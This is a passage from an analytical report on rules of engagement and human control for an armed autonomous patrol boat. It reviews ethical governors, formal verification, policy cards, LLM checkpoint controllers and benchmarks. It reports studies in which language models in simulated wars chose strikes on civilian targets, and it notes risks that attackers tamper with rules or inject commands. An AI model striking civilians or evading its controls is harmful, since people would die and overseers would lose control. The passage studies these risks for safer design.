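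| "Hostile intent" | Is the other boat about to attack? | Judgement |
| "Confirmed" | Has the officer confirmed it, and on good enough evidence? | Sensor for the officer's button, judgement for the evidence |
| "Lesser means" | Which milder measures are available? | Sensor, once somebody has listed them |
| "Will do" | Would any of them stop the threat? | Judgement |

Sensor readings are enough to answer about half the questions in the table, mostly those about the patrol boat itself. The questions about the other crew need judgement.

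Missing information causes a less obvious problem. Many logic programs treat a statement as false if they cannot prove it. This is safe for *H*, because a boat that cannot prove hostile intent will hold fire, but it is dangerous for *L*. If the software has no information on whether moving away would work, it will conclude that no lesser means would work, which meets one of the conditions for firing. The engineer can avoid this by adding a third value, "unknown", and requiring evidence that each milder measure on a list has failed or would fail, though somebody still has to write the list.

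### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues demonstrated a prototype "ethical governor" in 2009, with funding from the US Army. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, report that researchers generally credit this group with the first working system of its kind. Arkin took the name from the governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The software sits between the part of a robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out, and it examines every lethal action on the way:

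1. The robot's sensors label each possible target, for example as a combatant or a noncombatant, with a degree of certainty. Planners set the certainty required before the mission.
2. The governor turns the sensor data and mission data into statements such as "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It retrieves the constraints in force. The law of war sits in a long-term memory that nobody can change without a special two-key permission, and the mission's ROE sit in a short-term memory.
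4. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the shot. One prohibition covers targets close to a cultural landmark.
5. If no prohibition applies, it looks for an obligation to use lethal force. If it finds none, it blocks the shot.
6. If the shot is still possible, it compares weapons and firing positions to limit collateral damage, and blocks the shot if the damage would be too great for the importance of the target.

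After blocking a shot, the governor reports which constraint was responsible, so that the operator or the robot's planning software can choose something else.

This structure was sensible for wartime, but two of its steps would work badly in the strait. Peacetime ROE mostly permit force and seldom require it, so step 5 would block nearly every use of force. An engineer might avoid this by coding unit self-defence as an obligation, as American rules describe it, but the governor would then fire at any apparent threat to the unit that no prohibition covered.

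Step 6 starts with the most effective weapon and moves to a less effective one only if there is no acceptable way to use the first. A rule that requires lesser means first would need the opposite order, beginning with a siren or a retreat. The calculation also concerns damage to bystanders and their property, so, like other wartime proportionality software, it would leave out harm to the person in the fast boat.

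Arkin's group assumed that the robot could identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. Dennis and Fisher note that the case studies supplied this information as part of the scenario, so the studies tested the robot's reasoning but not its sensing. Researchers later adapted the design to monitor conversations between Parkinson's patients and their carers, where a mistake does much less harm. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that researchers on such projects get "little or no feedback" and that only the Department of Defense could say whether it meant to use the governor.

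### Proving that a program follows its rules

Engineers can test the five-line rule by running it many times, but it is also small enough for them to check every case. The terms *W*, *H* and *L* can each be true, false or unknown, which gives 27 combinations. The stop order may be on or off, and the officer may or may not have authorised fire, so there are 108 cases. The boat should be able to fire in only one of them. If the program treats an unknown *L* as false, the boat can fire in two, and checking every case will find the extra one.

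Model checking automates this kind of search. An engineer describes a program's possible states and the steps between them, and a tool searches them all for violations of a stated property. Real software has far more than 108 states because the order of events also matters. For example, a warning may have gone to a different boat, or the stop order may arrive while the gun is turning.

Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a program that chooses between emergency plans for an uncrewed aircraft. A separate planner proposes the plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as avoiding collisions with people, avoiding collisions with aircraft or obeying the rules of the air. ETHAN ranks the violations under a policy written for the situation and picks the least bad plan. Its developers used model checking to prove that it chose a plan that broke a principle only when all the other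 available plans were worse.

ETHAN's approach would be useful in the strait, where every option may break some rule. Moving aside might take the patrol boat across a shipping lane, and staying put might cause a collision. But the proof covers only the choice between labelled plans. It would still hold if the planner labelled a crowded beach as empty and ETHAN chose to crash there because of that label.

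Verification also becomes much harder if the program learns. ETHAN's developers kept the learning and planning software separate from the small rule-based part that made the final choice, and verified only the rule-based part. This is probably the best use of formal proof for ROE. A complicated system can propose actions as long as a simple one, which engineers can check completely, decides whether to fire.

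### Policies that software checks while it runs

ROE change more often than software does, so it helps to keep them in a separate file that lawyers and commanders can replace. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard format for such files. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, an object, a condition and one of three results: allow, deny or escalate to a person. Any exception must state who approved it, why, and for how long. A validator rejects incomplete or contradictory files before deployment. While the agent runs, a gateway compares each attempted action with the rules and records the result.

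In the bank example, an agent may make a payment of up to 2,000 if, among other things, the customer has passed an identity check and the risk score is below 0.70. The amount is a fact in the bank's records, but the risk score is a judgement expressed as a number. A rule about "hostile intent above 0.70" would hide a judgement in the same way.

Mavračić also wrote a card for an assistant that plans missions for a coalition's drones. The card denies any autonomous use of weapons and sends every choice of target to a person. The example shows that the format can express such rules, but does not test whether an agent would obey them. The "escalate" result suits the unknown values in the strait, as long as the drafter also decides what happens if nobody answers. For lethal force, the request should then be denied.

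*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much larger scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. The armed forces would register each machine to a legal person responsible for it. A planner would write the mission plan in the usual military format and pair its paragraphs with exact rules, each stating a condition, an act the rule permits or forbids, and any notice the machine must give. An officer would approve the plan by signing it cryptographically, which would put that officer's name on record.

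The machine would then carry what Blycha and colleagues call a legal interlock. On a drone or a boat, a dedicated chip would check each manoeuvre against the signed rules before the machine carried it out, even without a radio link. The machine's authority would lapse when it reached limits set in the plan. A commander could also require approval from several interlocks, each run separately by a different officer, before the machine used force, so that a hacker who controlled one of them could not authorise a shot. A machine that directed others could not give them more authority than it had.

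The architecture is still a design. Its military example is a fictional exercise in which a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains with four rules on its chip and two on a server. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. They write that the architecture may prevent a failure "by construction", but acknowledge that this still needs a formal specification and an explicit account of possible attacks. Supercomputer simulations are comparing the harm done by AI agents with and without the architecture, but the results are not yet available.

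Blycha and colleagues also say that the interlock would leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. The system would record an officer's approval of a request but could not prevent the officer from approving it without thinking. The architecture would therefore be most useful for limits that a chip can check by itself, such as area and time, and for helping investigators establish who approved which rule after an incident.

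### Ten rules at a simulated checkpoint

A language model can read ROE in plain English, so using one might avoid having to translate every term into code. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models as controllers of a simulated four-gate military checkpoint guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots.

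They wrote 30 rules, ten of which were ROE. One bars lethal or violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Others require the machines to identify unknown people before escalating, to try de-escalation before force, and to fall back on defensive monitoring if someone's intent is ambiguous. An operator's instructions cannot override the ROE. The other 20 rules cover what each machine can do and workflow, such as keeping at least one machine at each gate.

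The system handles a command in five steps:

1. A retrieval program scores all 30 rules by how closely their wording resembles the command.
2. It puts the three highest-scoring rules into a prompt, along with the position and status of each machine.
3. The language model writes a plan as a list of machines and instructions.
4. A "JudgeLLM" checks the plan against the rules. It is the same language model with a different prompt.
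5. The machines carry out the plan, and the judge uses their reports to check what happened.

The retrieval step is a weak point. Part of the score is the number of words the command and the rule share, divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. The command "An unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate" shares only the word "is" with the rule on lethal force. In Solanki and colleagues' example of an unknown vehicle, the program retrieved an inspection procedure, the rule on identification and a rule on restricted zones, so the planner did not receive the rules on lethal force or ambiguous intent. All ten ROE total about 100 words, and the prompt could easily have included them all.

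The researchers gave the same ten commands to four open models on an ordinary desktop computer without a graphics processor. The table gives the share of missions the judge counted as successful.

| Type of command | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine control | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Unknown vehicle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Recovery after an incident or lost coverage | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
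| Several events at once | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Gemma-2B, the smallest model, was also the fastest. It took 4.17 seconds on average from command to completion, compared with 6.79 for Qwen. On a stricter measure requiring every action and rule to be exactly right, Gemma still scored 100%, while LLaMA fell from 80% to 70%.

These results provide little evidence about ROE compliance. If each model ran each command once, the percentages are possible only if the "unknown vehicle" and "policy test" rows contain one command each. The command meant to provoke a violation was to send every machine to the east gate, which breaks a workflow rule about covering the other gates. None of the commands involved using force, so the experiment did not test the rule on lethal force. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level,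 with a true success rate as low as 74%.

The scores are also hard to interpret because each model judged its own plans. Solanki and colleagues separately report that Qwen correctly recognised 78% of what they treat as successful missions, which is hard to reconcile with its success in only about two missions out of ten. The experiment is good evidence that a small model on a cheap computer can turn commands and rules into workable plans within seconds. A navy would need to test such a model in many more encounters, including some in which firing was tempting but wrong, before trusting it with ROE.

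### How language models handle legal and engagement rules

Larger language models have chosen targets in simulated wars. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the simulation that Rivera and colleagues had used to study escalation. Six fictional countries, all run by the same model, fought an air war over 14 turns. Each country chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Drinkall ran 30 wars with each of three models, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

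Drinkall used four metrics. One counts strikes per war on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals, and another counts those on "dual-use" targets, such as ports and power stations, which both civilians and armed forces use. The other two measure expected civilian deaths from the strikes the models chose, as the average per strike and the worst strike in each war. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths based on three historical attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

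| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars with at least one strike on a civilian target | About 67% | About 33% | About 17% |
| Civilian strikes per war | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per war | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

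All three models attacked civilian targets and accepted more harm late in a war than early on. LLaMA's worst strikes were significantly more harmful than GPT-4o's. Only LLaMA and Gemini had a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes, and the models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. The region made little difference to civilian strikes.

Half of the 30 actions available to the models were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human comparison group. For the strait, the bigger problem is that the simulation begins with a war. Drinkall does not count bombing an airbase or a warship as a violation, though peacetime ROE would forbid nearly all such attacks. The study is therefore evidence that these models did not reliably keep to a basic legal limit over a long crisis, but it does not measure how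 often they would comply with peacetime rules.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, ROE and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Even the strong models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners than on weapons control or hostile intent.

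A high score on this test means that a model's answers match the American rules. One question tests the American rule that a response in self-defence may be more intense than the hostile act, and Johns and colleagues mark as wrong the answer that force should always be kept to the absolute minimum. That answer is closer to the law-enforcement standard, so a model could score well while giving poor advice to a European coastguard. A few models also refused to answer some questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters. Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure, which is fair for an adviser, but a refusal might be the safest response from software that controls a gun.

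*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, including 12 "hybrid" or "grey-zone" confrontations. It measured how often a model recommended something lawful when a scenario contained a legal constraint. The strongest commercial models mostly did, while small models meant for devices in the field recommended unlawful actions in nearly 70% of cases.

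Li and colleagues also found that performance fell badly when they compressed models to four bits per number to fit small computers, and that violations fell when models reasoned step by step before answering. In the checkpoint experiment, Solanki and colleagues compressed all four models to four bits and allowed no free-text reasoning outside a fixed format. They had practical reasons for both choices, and a boat that has to run its model on board may require the same trade-off between speed and compliance.

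*MA-Bench* (October 2026) tests whether language models can plan military operations competently. Its scoring gives more weight to serious errors and includes a veto. This would be a good idea for ROE tests too, because a model that handles 99 boats correctly but shoots someone fishing from the hundredth should not pass with 99%.

### Whether software can guarantee compliance

A guarantee that software will comply with ROE depends on four premises: engineers can state the rules exactly, the rules cover the cases that arise, sensors can establish the facts, and the checker is reliable. Each premise holds for only some rules.

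Rules about areas, times and distances can be worded exactly. This is much harder for terms such as "hostile intent" or "lesser means", as the table for the strait suggests. Martins (1994) argued in the *Military Law Review* that American forces relied too heavily on a "legislative" model for teaching ROE to soldiers, as if writing a rule were enough to control behaviour. Software, unlike a tired soldier, will follow the text every time, which supporters of automation could offer as a reply. But this consistency makes drafting more important, because the software will also follow badly written rules.

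Small changes in wording can also change what a rule requires. The seventh of Solanki and colleagues' ROE bars the machines from entering restricted zones unless they have verified a threat. In the simplified prompt that the researchers print, this prohibition becomes an instruction to protect access points to restricted zones, so a robot could break the original rule by obeying the new version.

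Even exact rules may fail to fit an ordinary case. Another checkpoint rule limits the machines to observing and reporting if they suspect that noncombatants are present. In peacetime almost every driver is a noncombatant, yet the workflow rules require the machines to warn an unknown vehicle. Both rules have "high" priority, so the labels don't determine which one applies. An engineer could fix this conflict after noticing it, and a model checker could find others like it. A default such as "if no rule applies, do not fire" goes further by giving the software an answer in every case, but that answer may be a bad one, for instance when the unforeseen case is an attack on a ferry.

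A U.S. Naval Institute article partly blames the misattributed military signal in the *Vincennes* case on an operator who misused a console control. An ethical governor that received the same input would have applied its rules correctly to the wrong facts. A high certainty threshold helps only if the certainty figures are accurate, and false alarms are especially common when attacks are rare. Dennis and Fisher call the step from sensor data to logical statements under-explored, and most of the systems they surveyed either used very simple methods for it or relied on information supplied from outside.

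The checker can be the strongest part of the system if it is small enough to verify. A second language model is a much weaker check, especially if it is a copy of the first. Suppose a planner breaks a rule in 10% of its plans. An independent model that catches nine in ten violations would reduce this to 1%, but one that shares the planner's misunderstandings and catches only three in ten would reduce it only to 7%. Solanki and colleagues add that attackers could insert malicious commands or tamper with the stored rules. If the rules were altered, even a checker that worked perfectly would enforce the attacker's version.

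The general claim therefore fails for rules like the one in the strait, because two of its three conditions depend on judgements about other people. Engineers could realistically prove a narrower claim, that the gun will not fire without a logged warning, the officer's confirmation and a valid authorisation, assuming that the hardware works, but they could not prove that the officer was right.

### Software that only forbids

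The narrower guarantee suits software that can block a shot but can never order or approve one. If a person must authorise each shot anyway, adding such a veto can only reduce how often the gun fires. A mistake in the rules or the sensors may stop a lawful shot, but it cannot by itself cause an unlawful one. This would be a good trade-off for an uncrewed patrol boat, since the usual loss from a false veto is only the boat.

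The trade-off is worse when other people depend on the gun for protection. If explosive boats are heading for a ferry and a software error causes the veto to block the officer from firing, passengers may die. Attackers who learn what triggers the veto could also exploit it, perhaps by carrying children's life jackets on deck, as Taliban fighters exploited the rule against shooting unarmed men.

A veto may also make the officer less careful. After months of seeing the software block obvious mistakes, an officer may start to treat the absence of a veto as approval and fire in cases that would once have prompted more thought. Unlawful shots could then become more frequent than they were without the veto, even though the veto never directly causes a shot. The display should at least read "no veto" instead of "cleared to fire", and exercises should include unlawful targets that the software does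 not block.

Navies can limit these problems by basing vetoes on facts the boat can establish reliably, such as a stop order, an expired authorisation, a log that shows no warning, or a line of fire that crosses the ferry's known position. A veto based on the software's estimate of hostile intent would be much less reliable, and the estimate would be more useful as advice.

Even a simple veto can go wrong. If somebody jams the satellite signal, the patrol boat's software may wrongly calculate that the boat is outside its permitted area and block a shot that would save the ferry. An officer with an override could still fire, but the software would then no longer guarantee that the gun can't fire outside the area.

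## Designing autonomy that commanders can still control

An override on an armed autonomous boat helps only if the officer supervising the boat notices the problem, understands it and reaches the control before the gun fires. How often that happens depends on the design of the boat and of the officer's job, and a navy can measure it before sending the boat out.

### What controllability means

Controllability is the degree to which responsible people can foresee, limit, observe, change and stop what a system does in time to matter. It is not the same as having a person approve each shot. The captain of the *Vincennes* approved the missiles that hit Flight 655, but he was acting on false reports, so his approval gave him little control over whom they killed. A C-RAM gun fires at mortar rounds without approval for each shot, yet its crew decides when it is on and can predict fairly well what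 it will do.

The case for having a person approve each shot is strongest when people may die in peacetime, because the law-enforcement standard calls for a judgement about the particular threat. Investigators can also find out who gave the approval. But a fast missile leaves no time for approval, and an officer who approves fifty prompts a day may stop reading them.

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in 2013, arguing that pressing a button whenever a computer suggests it is not enough. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. First, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Second, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands its abilities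 and accepts responsibility for its effects. A patrol boat that fired on a boat carrying children because nobody had programmed it to hold fire in such a case would fail the first condition, whatever controls the officer had. The standard is demanding and probably close to what most people want, but a test engineer would struggle to turn it into a pass mark.

Devitt's "meaningful human command" emphasises the decisions commanders make beforehand, in an advance control directive. Commanders already set aims and limits for their subordinates and answer for the results, but have never controlled every shot. That arrangement suits missile defence and month-long patrols. But a good subordinate also notices when orders no longer fit the facts and asks for advice, whereas an autonomous boat will do so only if its designers foresaw the need.

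Controllability is a more modest idea than any of these, but a navy can test it one ability at a time. It does not determine who ought to decide or whether a shot is right. A perfectly controllable autonomous vessel would carry out an officer's order to sink an angler's boat.

| Ability | A possible test on the patrol boat |
|---|---|
| Foresee | Officers predict what the boat will do in encounters they have not seen, and testers then run the encounters |
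| Limit | Testers feed the boat false positions and expired orders, and check that the gun stays locked |
| Observe | Testers freeze the officer's screen without warning and ask what the boat is doing, what it will do next and which ROE are in force |
| Change | Officers send new ROE over a poor radio link, and testers time how long the boat takes to apply them |
| Stop | Officers order a halt at every stage from tracking to firing, and testers time how long the gun takes to become safe |

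A boat could do well on four of these and still be dangerous. The officer may be able to stop the gun in half a second, but if the picture on the screen is ten seconds old, the fast boat is already 180 metres from where it appears.

### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no agreed meaning. In 2016 American diplomats said it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

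Other parts of the January 2023 directive are easier to test. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before it continues. Suppose the officer authorises disabling fire for ten seconds, and after four seconds the fast boat passes behind a yacht. If the boat reappears at 12 seconds, the gun may not resume firing without more input from the operator.

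The controls must show trained operators which actions they must take and which the system takes by itself. They must also give clear feedback on the system's status and a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. Before a weapon enters service, reviewers check that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough. The directive therefore covers all five abilities to some extent, but sets no figures for them.

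Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The directive exempts some defensive systems from this review if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment ("materiel targets"). A supervising operator must be able to end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, even if the weapon has malfunctioned.

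For crewed ships and staffed bases, the exemption from senior review covers only defence against attacks that are time-critical or come in overwhelming numbers. A separate exemption, for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, has no such condition. On paper, a gun that protects an empty patrol boat can therefore avoid review in slower and less desperate situations than a gun that protects sailors. This may be because designers expected such guns to shoot only at other machines, but the text is open to argument, since a boat with people aboard is still equipment. The safer reading is that a gun intended to fire on crewed boats falls outside the exemption, and a revised directive could easily make this explicit.

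An exempt weapon must still undergo testing and legal review and comply with ROE. A weapon that has passed senior review needs a new review if its mission, surroundings or targets change beyond what the earlier approval covered. Moving a gun from a wartime harbour to a peacetime strait would seem to require one, because the lawful targets are so different.

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review for urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of such waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Outsiders still learn little about individual weapons. DefenseScoop's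 *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular system.

### The 2026 memorandum and the revision it ordered

President Trump made controllability an explicit aim of American policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor how a system runs and what outcomes it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed".

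That definition covers observing, changing and stopping. Foreseeing and limiting fall mostly under the memorandum's other terms, such as reliability (performing as required under given conditions) and steerability (shaping a system's internal behaviour towards set objectives). The definition also includes no time requirement. Someone who read the patrol boat's log the next morning, after the angler had died, and then corrected the software would still have monitored outcomes and taken corrective action.

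CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* interprets the requirement as applying to AI software as well as the munitions it directs, and recommends that the revised directive cover software that selects targets and assigns weapons to them. If a program ashore classifies a contact in the strait as hostile and sends the nearest boat to respond, even a careful review of the boat alone would miss the software that selected the target.

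The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A navy has good reason to want this, but it means the patrol boat's manufacturer could not switch off the fleet itself if it discovered a dangerous fault. The navy would therefore need someone on duty at all hours who could. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, assess a policy that places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators, which gives commanders even more need of working controls.

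The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 edition remains the best public guide. The Pentagon may have issued a revision without publishing it, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a new command for autonomous systems is due to begin initial operations by October 2027.

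Congress may add its own requirements. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a list in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or terminate, include a fail-safe for taking manual control, and provide adequate monitoring data. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. These requirements come closer than either the directive or the memorandum to something an engineer could test against.

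Britain and China set different limits on autonomous weapons. In its 2022 policy on defence AI, Britain opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. It accepts that this involvement may consist of setting a system's limits in advance, and cites defending a warship against hypersonic missiles as a case where a person would be too slow. British policy therefore does not require an officer to approve each shot either, although British law on self-defence would still apply to a shot at the fast boat.

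China told the UN expert group in 2022 that unacceptable autonomous weapons have five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, almost any working off switch would take the patrol boat out of the category. The British wording covers many more weapons, but its requirements are vaguer.

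### Design choices for a peacetime patrol

**Separate authority.** The patrol boat needs separate permissions for moving, warning and firing, each with its own expiry time. The officer could then let it steer and hail by itself for a week while personally approving every shot at a boat. The wiring should be separate too, so that the gun needs a signal the navigation computer cannot send. Separate permissions would also stop a single command from having two effects, as the order to ready the Patriot launchers did. The drawbacks are more settings to get wrong and some lost seconds if the officer has to change several at once.

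Software settings alone are a weak form of separation. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can apparently carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on a target, but the drones' owner could loosen that restraint by changing a procedure. If the patrol boat's gun can physically fire without approval, the navy also has to control who may change the setting that prevents it from doing so.

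The boat should use responses it can reverse, such as hailing or moving away, before those it cannot. Disabling fire comes near the end because a bullet that misses the engine may hit the helmsman. Some responses are hard to place in this order. The boat can switch off a jammer or fire-control radar at once, but the jamming may already have caused a collision, and the radar may already have frightened the other crew. Working through the steps also takes time, and an opponent who has watched a few encounters will know how close a boat can come before the patrol boat does anything serious. The officer therefore needs a way to skip steps, and the software should record each step skipped.

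Software can lock an autonomous boat's gun outside a set area or after a deadline. Jamming can corrupt the satellite position that the software relies on, but the boat can check that position against radar bearings to a lighthouse. Mechanical stops on the gun mount work without satellites and can keep the barrel from pointing at the deck or too high. The navy can also load only 20 rounds. An attacker can exploit these limits by staying just outside the area or sending more boats than the ammunition can stop.

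When the patrol boat loses contact, it should fall back to the stricter rules, under which it may not fire at boats. Designers should define contact to require that the officer is receiving fresh pictures, because a radio link may still carry commands after the video has frozen. With a two-second limit on the age of the pictures, the fast boat could move about 36 metres before the gun locked. But a tight limit makes it easier for an opponent to disarm the patrol boat by jamming it for a few seconds at a time.

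New rules of engagement should carry a digital signature and a version number. Restrictions can take effect as soon as they arrive, but new permissions to use force should wait until the boat has reported which version it holds and an officer has confirmed that it is the right one. Until then, the boat should follow the stricter of the old and new rules. This delays any urgent loosening of the rules, and anyone who stole the signing key could disarm every boat with a false restriction. But if new permissions took effect on arrival, the thief could authorize the boats to use force.

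**Recall.** Officers need to be able to bring the boat home at any time, preferably over a second radio link on different frequencies. Operators can also divert some missiles in flight, but they cannot call back a bullet, so they have to stop a gun before it fires. A recall link also gives hackers another way in, and they could use it to remove the boat from the strait without damaging it.

The boat's log should hold the sensor data, the software version, the ROE in force and what the officer's screen showed, all timestamped by the same clock. Without recorded data, investigators of the *Vincennes* shooting might have wrongly believed that the airliner was diving. The log should also include near misses, and the Senate committee's draft would create a repository for them alongside failures and unintended behaviour. Keeping a copy on shore protects the evidence if the boat sinks, but sending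 it uses radio capacity, and anyone who captures a log can study the boat's thresholds.

### Whether supervisors can step in soon enough

Suppose the navy sets the gun to send an alert ten seconds before it fires, and to fire unless the officer objects. The picture takes one second to reach the shore. The officer needs three seconds to notice the alert and eight to look properly at the boat, and the order to stop takes another second to reach the gun. The total is 13 seconds, so the order arrives three seconds after the gun has fired.

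The average officer is the wrong basis for choosing the delay. In a study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. If officers vary as much, a delay that suits most of them will still fail regularly.

Supervisors also tend to stop checking equipment that usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers did two flight tasks by hand while a program monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch did much better, which suggests that the flight tasks were a large part of the problem.

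Linda Skitka and colleagues found in 1999 that people could be less accurate with a computer aid than without one. Students flew a simulated mission with gauges that were always correct, and some also had an aid that was usually correct. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid wrongly recommended an action, about two-thirds followed it even though the gauges contradicted it.

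Most of these volunteers were not military officers, and they knew that nobody would die. Officers under real pressure could do better or worse. But the Patriot crews of 2003 were professionals in a war, and they also trusted wrong labels. Training may not be a quick remedy. In a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. Over-reliance levelled off only among people who knew more. A half-day course might therefore make naval officers worse at supervising these systems.

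One officer may have to watch several boats. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines a person can manage with a simple formula:

number of machines = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work unattended, and interaction time is how long a person must then attend to it. If each patrol boat has a neglect time of 9.5 minutes and an interaction time of 30 seconds, one officer could in theory manage 20 boats.

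An officer who did so would be busy every second of the shift. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel who supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, and reported in 2007 that performance and awareness dropped significantly at 16. They suggested that people do markedly worse once they are busy more than about 70% of the time. At that limit, the officer would supervise at most 14 patrol boats.

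Even 14 armed boats are far too many for one officer, because a workload limit does not prevent two emergencies from happening at once. If each boat needs attention 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that another boat needs the officer at the same moment is as follows:

| Boats per officer | Chance that another boat also needs attention |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 10 | 37% |
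| 14 | 49% |
| 20 | 62% |

The real figures would probably be worse, since bad weather affects every boat in the strait and an attacker can deliberately approach several. One officer might reasonably supervise ten unarmed boats that only watch and report. For boats that may have to fire at people, the navy would need either one officer per boat or enough officers in a shared pool that one could take over immediately.

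Airport security staff see occasional fake images of weapons in the bags they screen, which keeps them alert and measures how many they miss. The navy could show officers simulated contacts in the same way, provided that no simulated contact could ever reach the gun's software. The most useful measure is probably to make the gun wait for the officer's approval instead of firing unless the officer objects. An inattentive officer might then miss a chance to defend the boat, but against crewed boats in peacetime, that mistake is much easier to put right than a shot fired because the officer wasn't paying attention.

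### The patrol boat with these controls

These choices give the officer more time. We assume the patrol boat needs 30 seconds to turn and reach 25 knots, and the fast boat follows it at 35 knots.

| Time | Distance | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 3.7 km | The camera picks up the fast boat | |
| 0:10 | 3.5 km | The patrol boat alerts the officer, hails in several languages and starts to turn | The boat, within its limits for moving and warning |
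| 0:30 | 3.2 km | It heads for its own country's undisputed waters | The boat |
| 2:00 | 2.7 km | The fast boat is still following, and the patrol boat fires a flare | The officer |
| 5:00 | 1.8 km | The officer asks the force commander to release disabling fire and sends for a crewed ship | The officer |
| 9:10 | 0.5 km | The patrol boat fires at the engine, or locks its gun and erases its secrets | The officer, if the commander has released disabling fire |
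| 10:45 | 0 | The fast boat catches up | |

Most anglers and smugglers would have left within the first few minutes, without anyone pointing a gun at them. If the fast boat keeps following, the officer has better evidence of hostile intent and enough time to ask for authority. At 9:10 the officer still has to decide whether anyone's life is in danger. If only the patrol boat is at risk and there may be people in the fast boat, the officer should risk losing the patrol boat rather than fire.

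If the radio fails at 3:00, the boat keeps withdrawing and hailing but still cannot fire its gun at other boats, so the navy may lose the boat.

This plan depends on the patrol boat being free to retreat. If a ferry is passing behind it, withdrawing would expose the ferry's passengers and the officer would again have about two minutes to decide, so the ferry needs a crewed escort as well. A neighbour that wanted the strait to itself could also exploit the retreats by chasing the boat off every morning, and the coastal state would have to respond with a crewed ship or protests.

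### What testing would have to show

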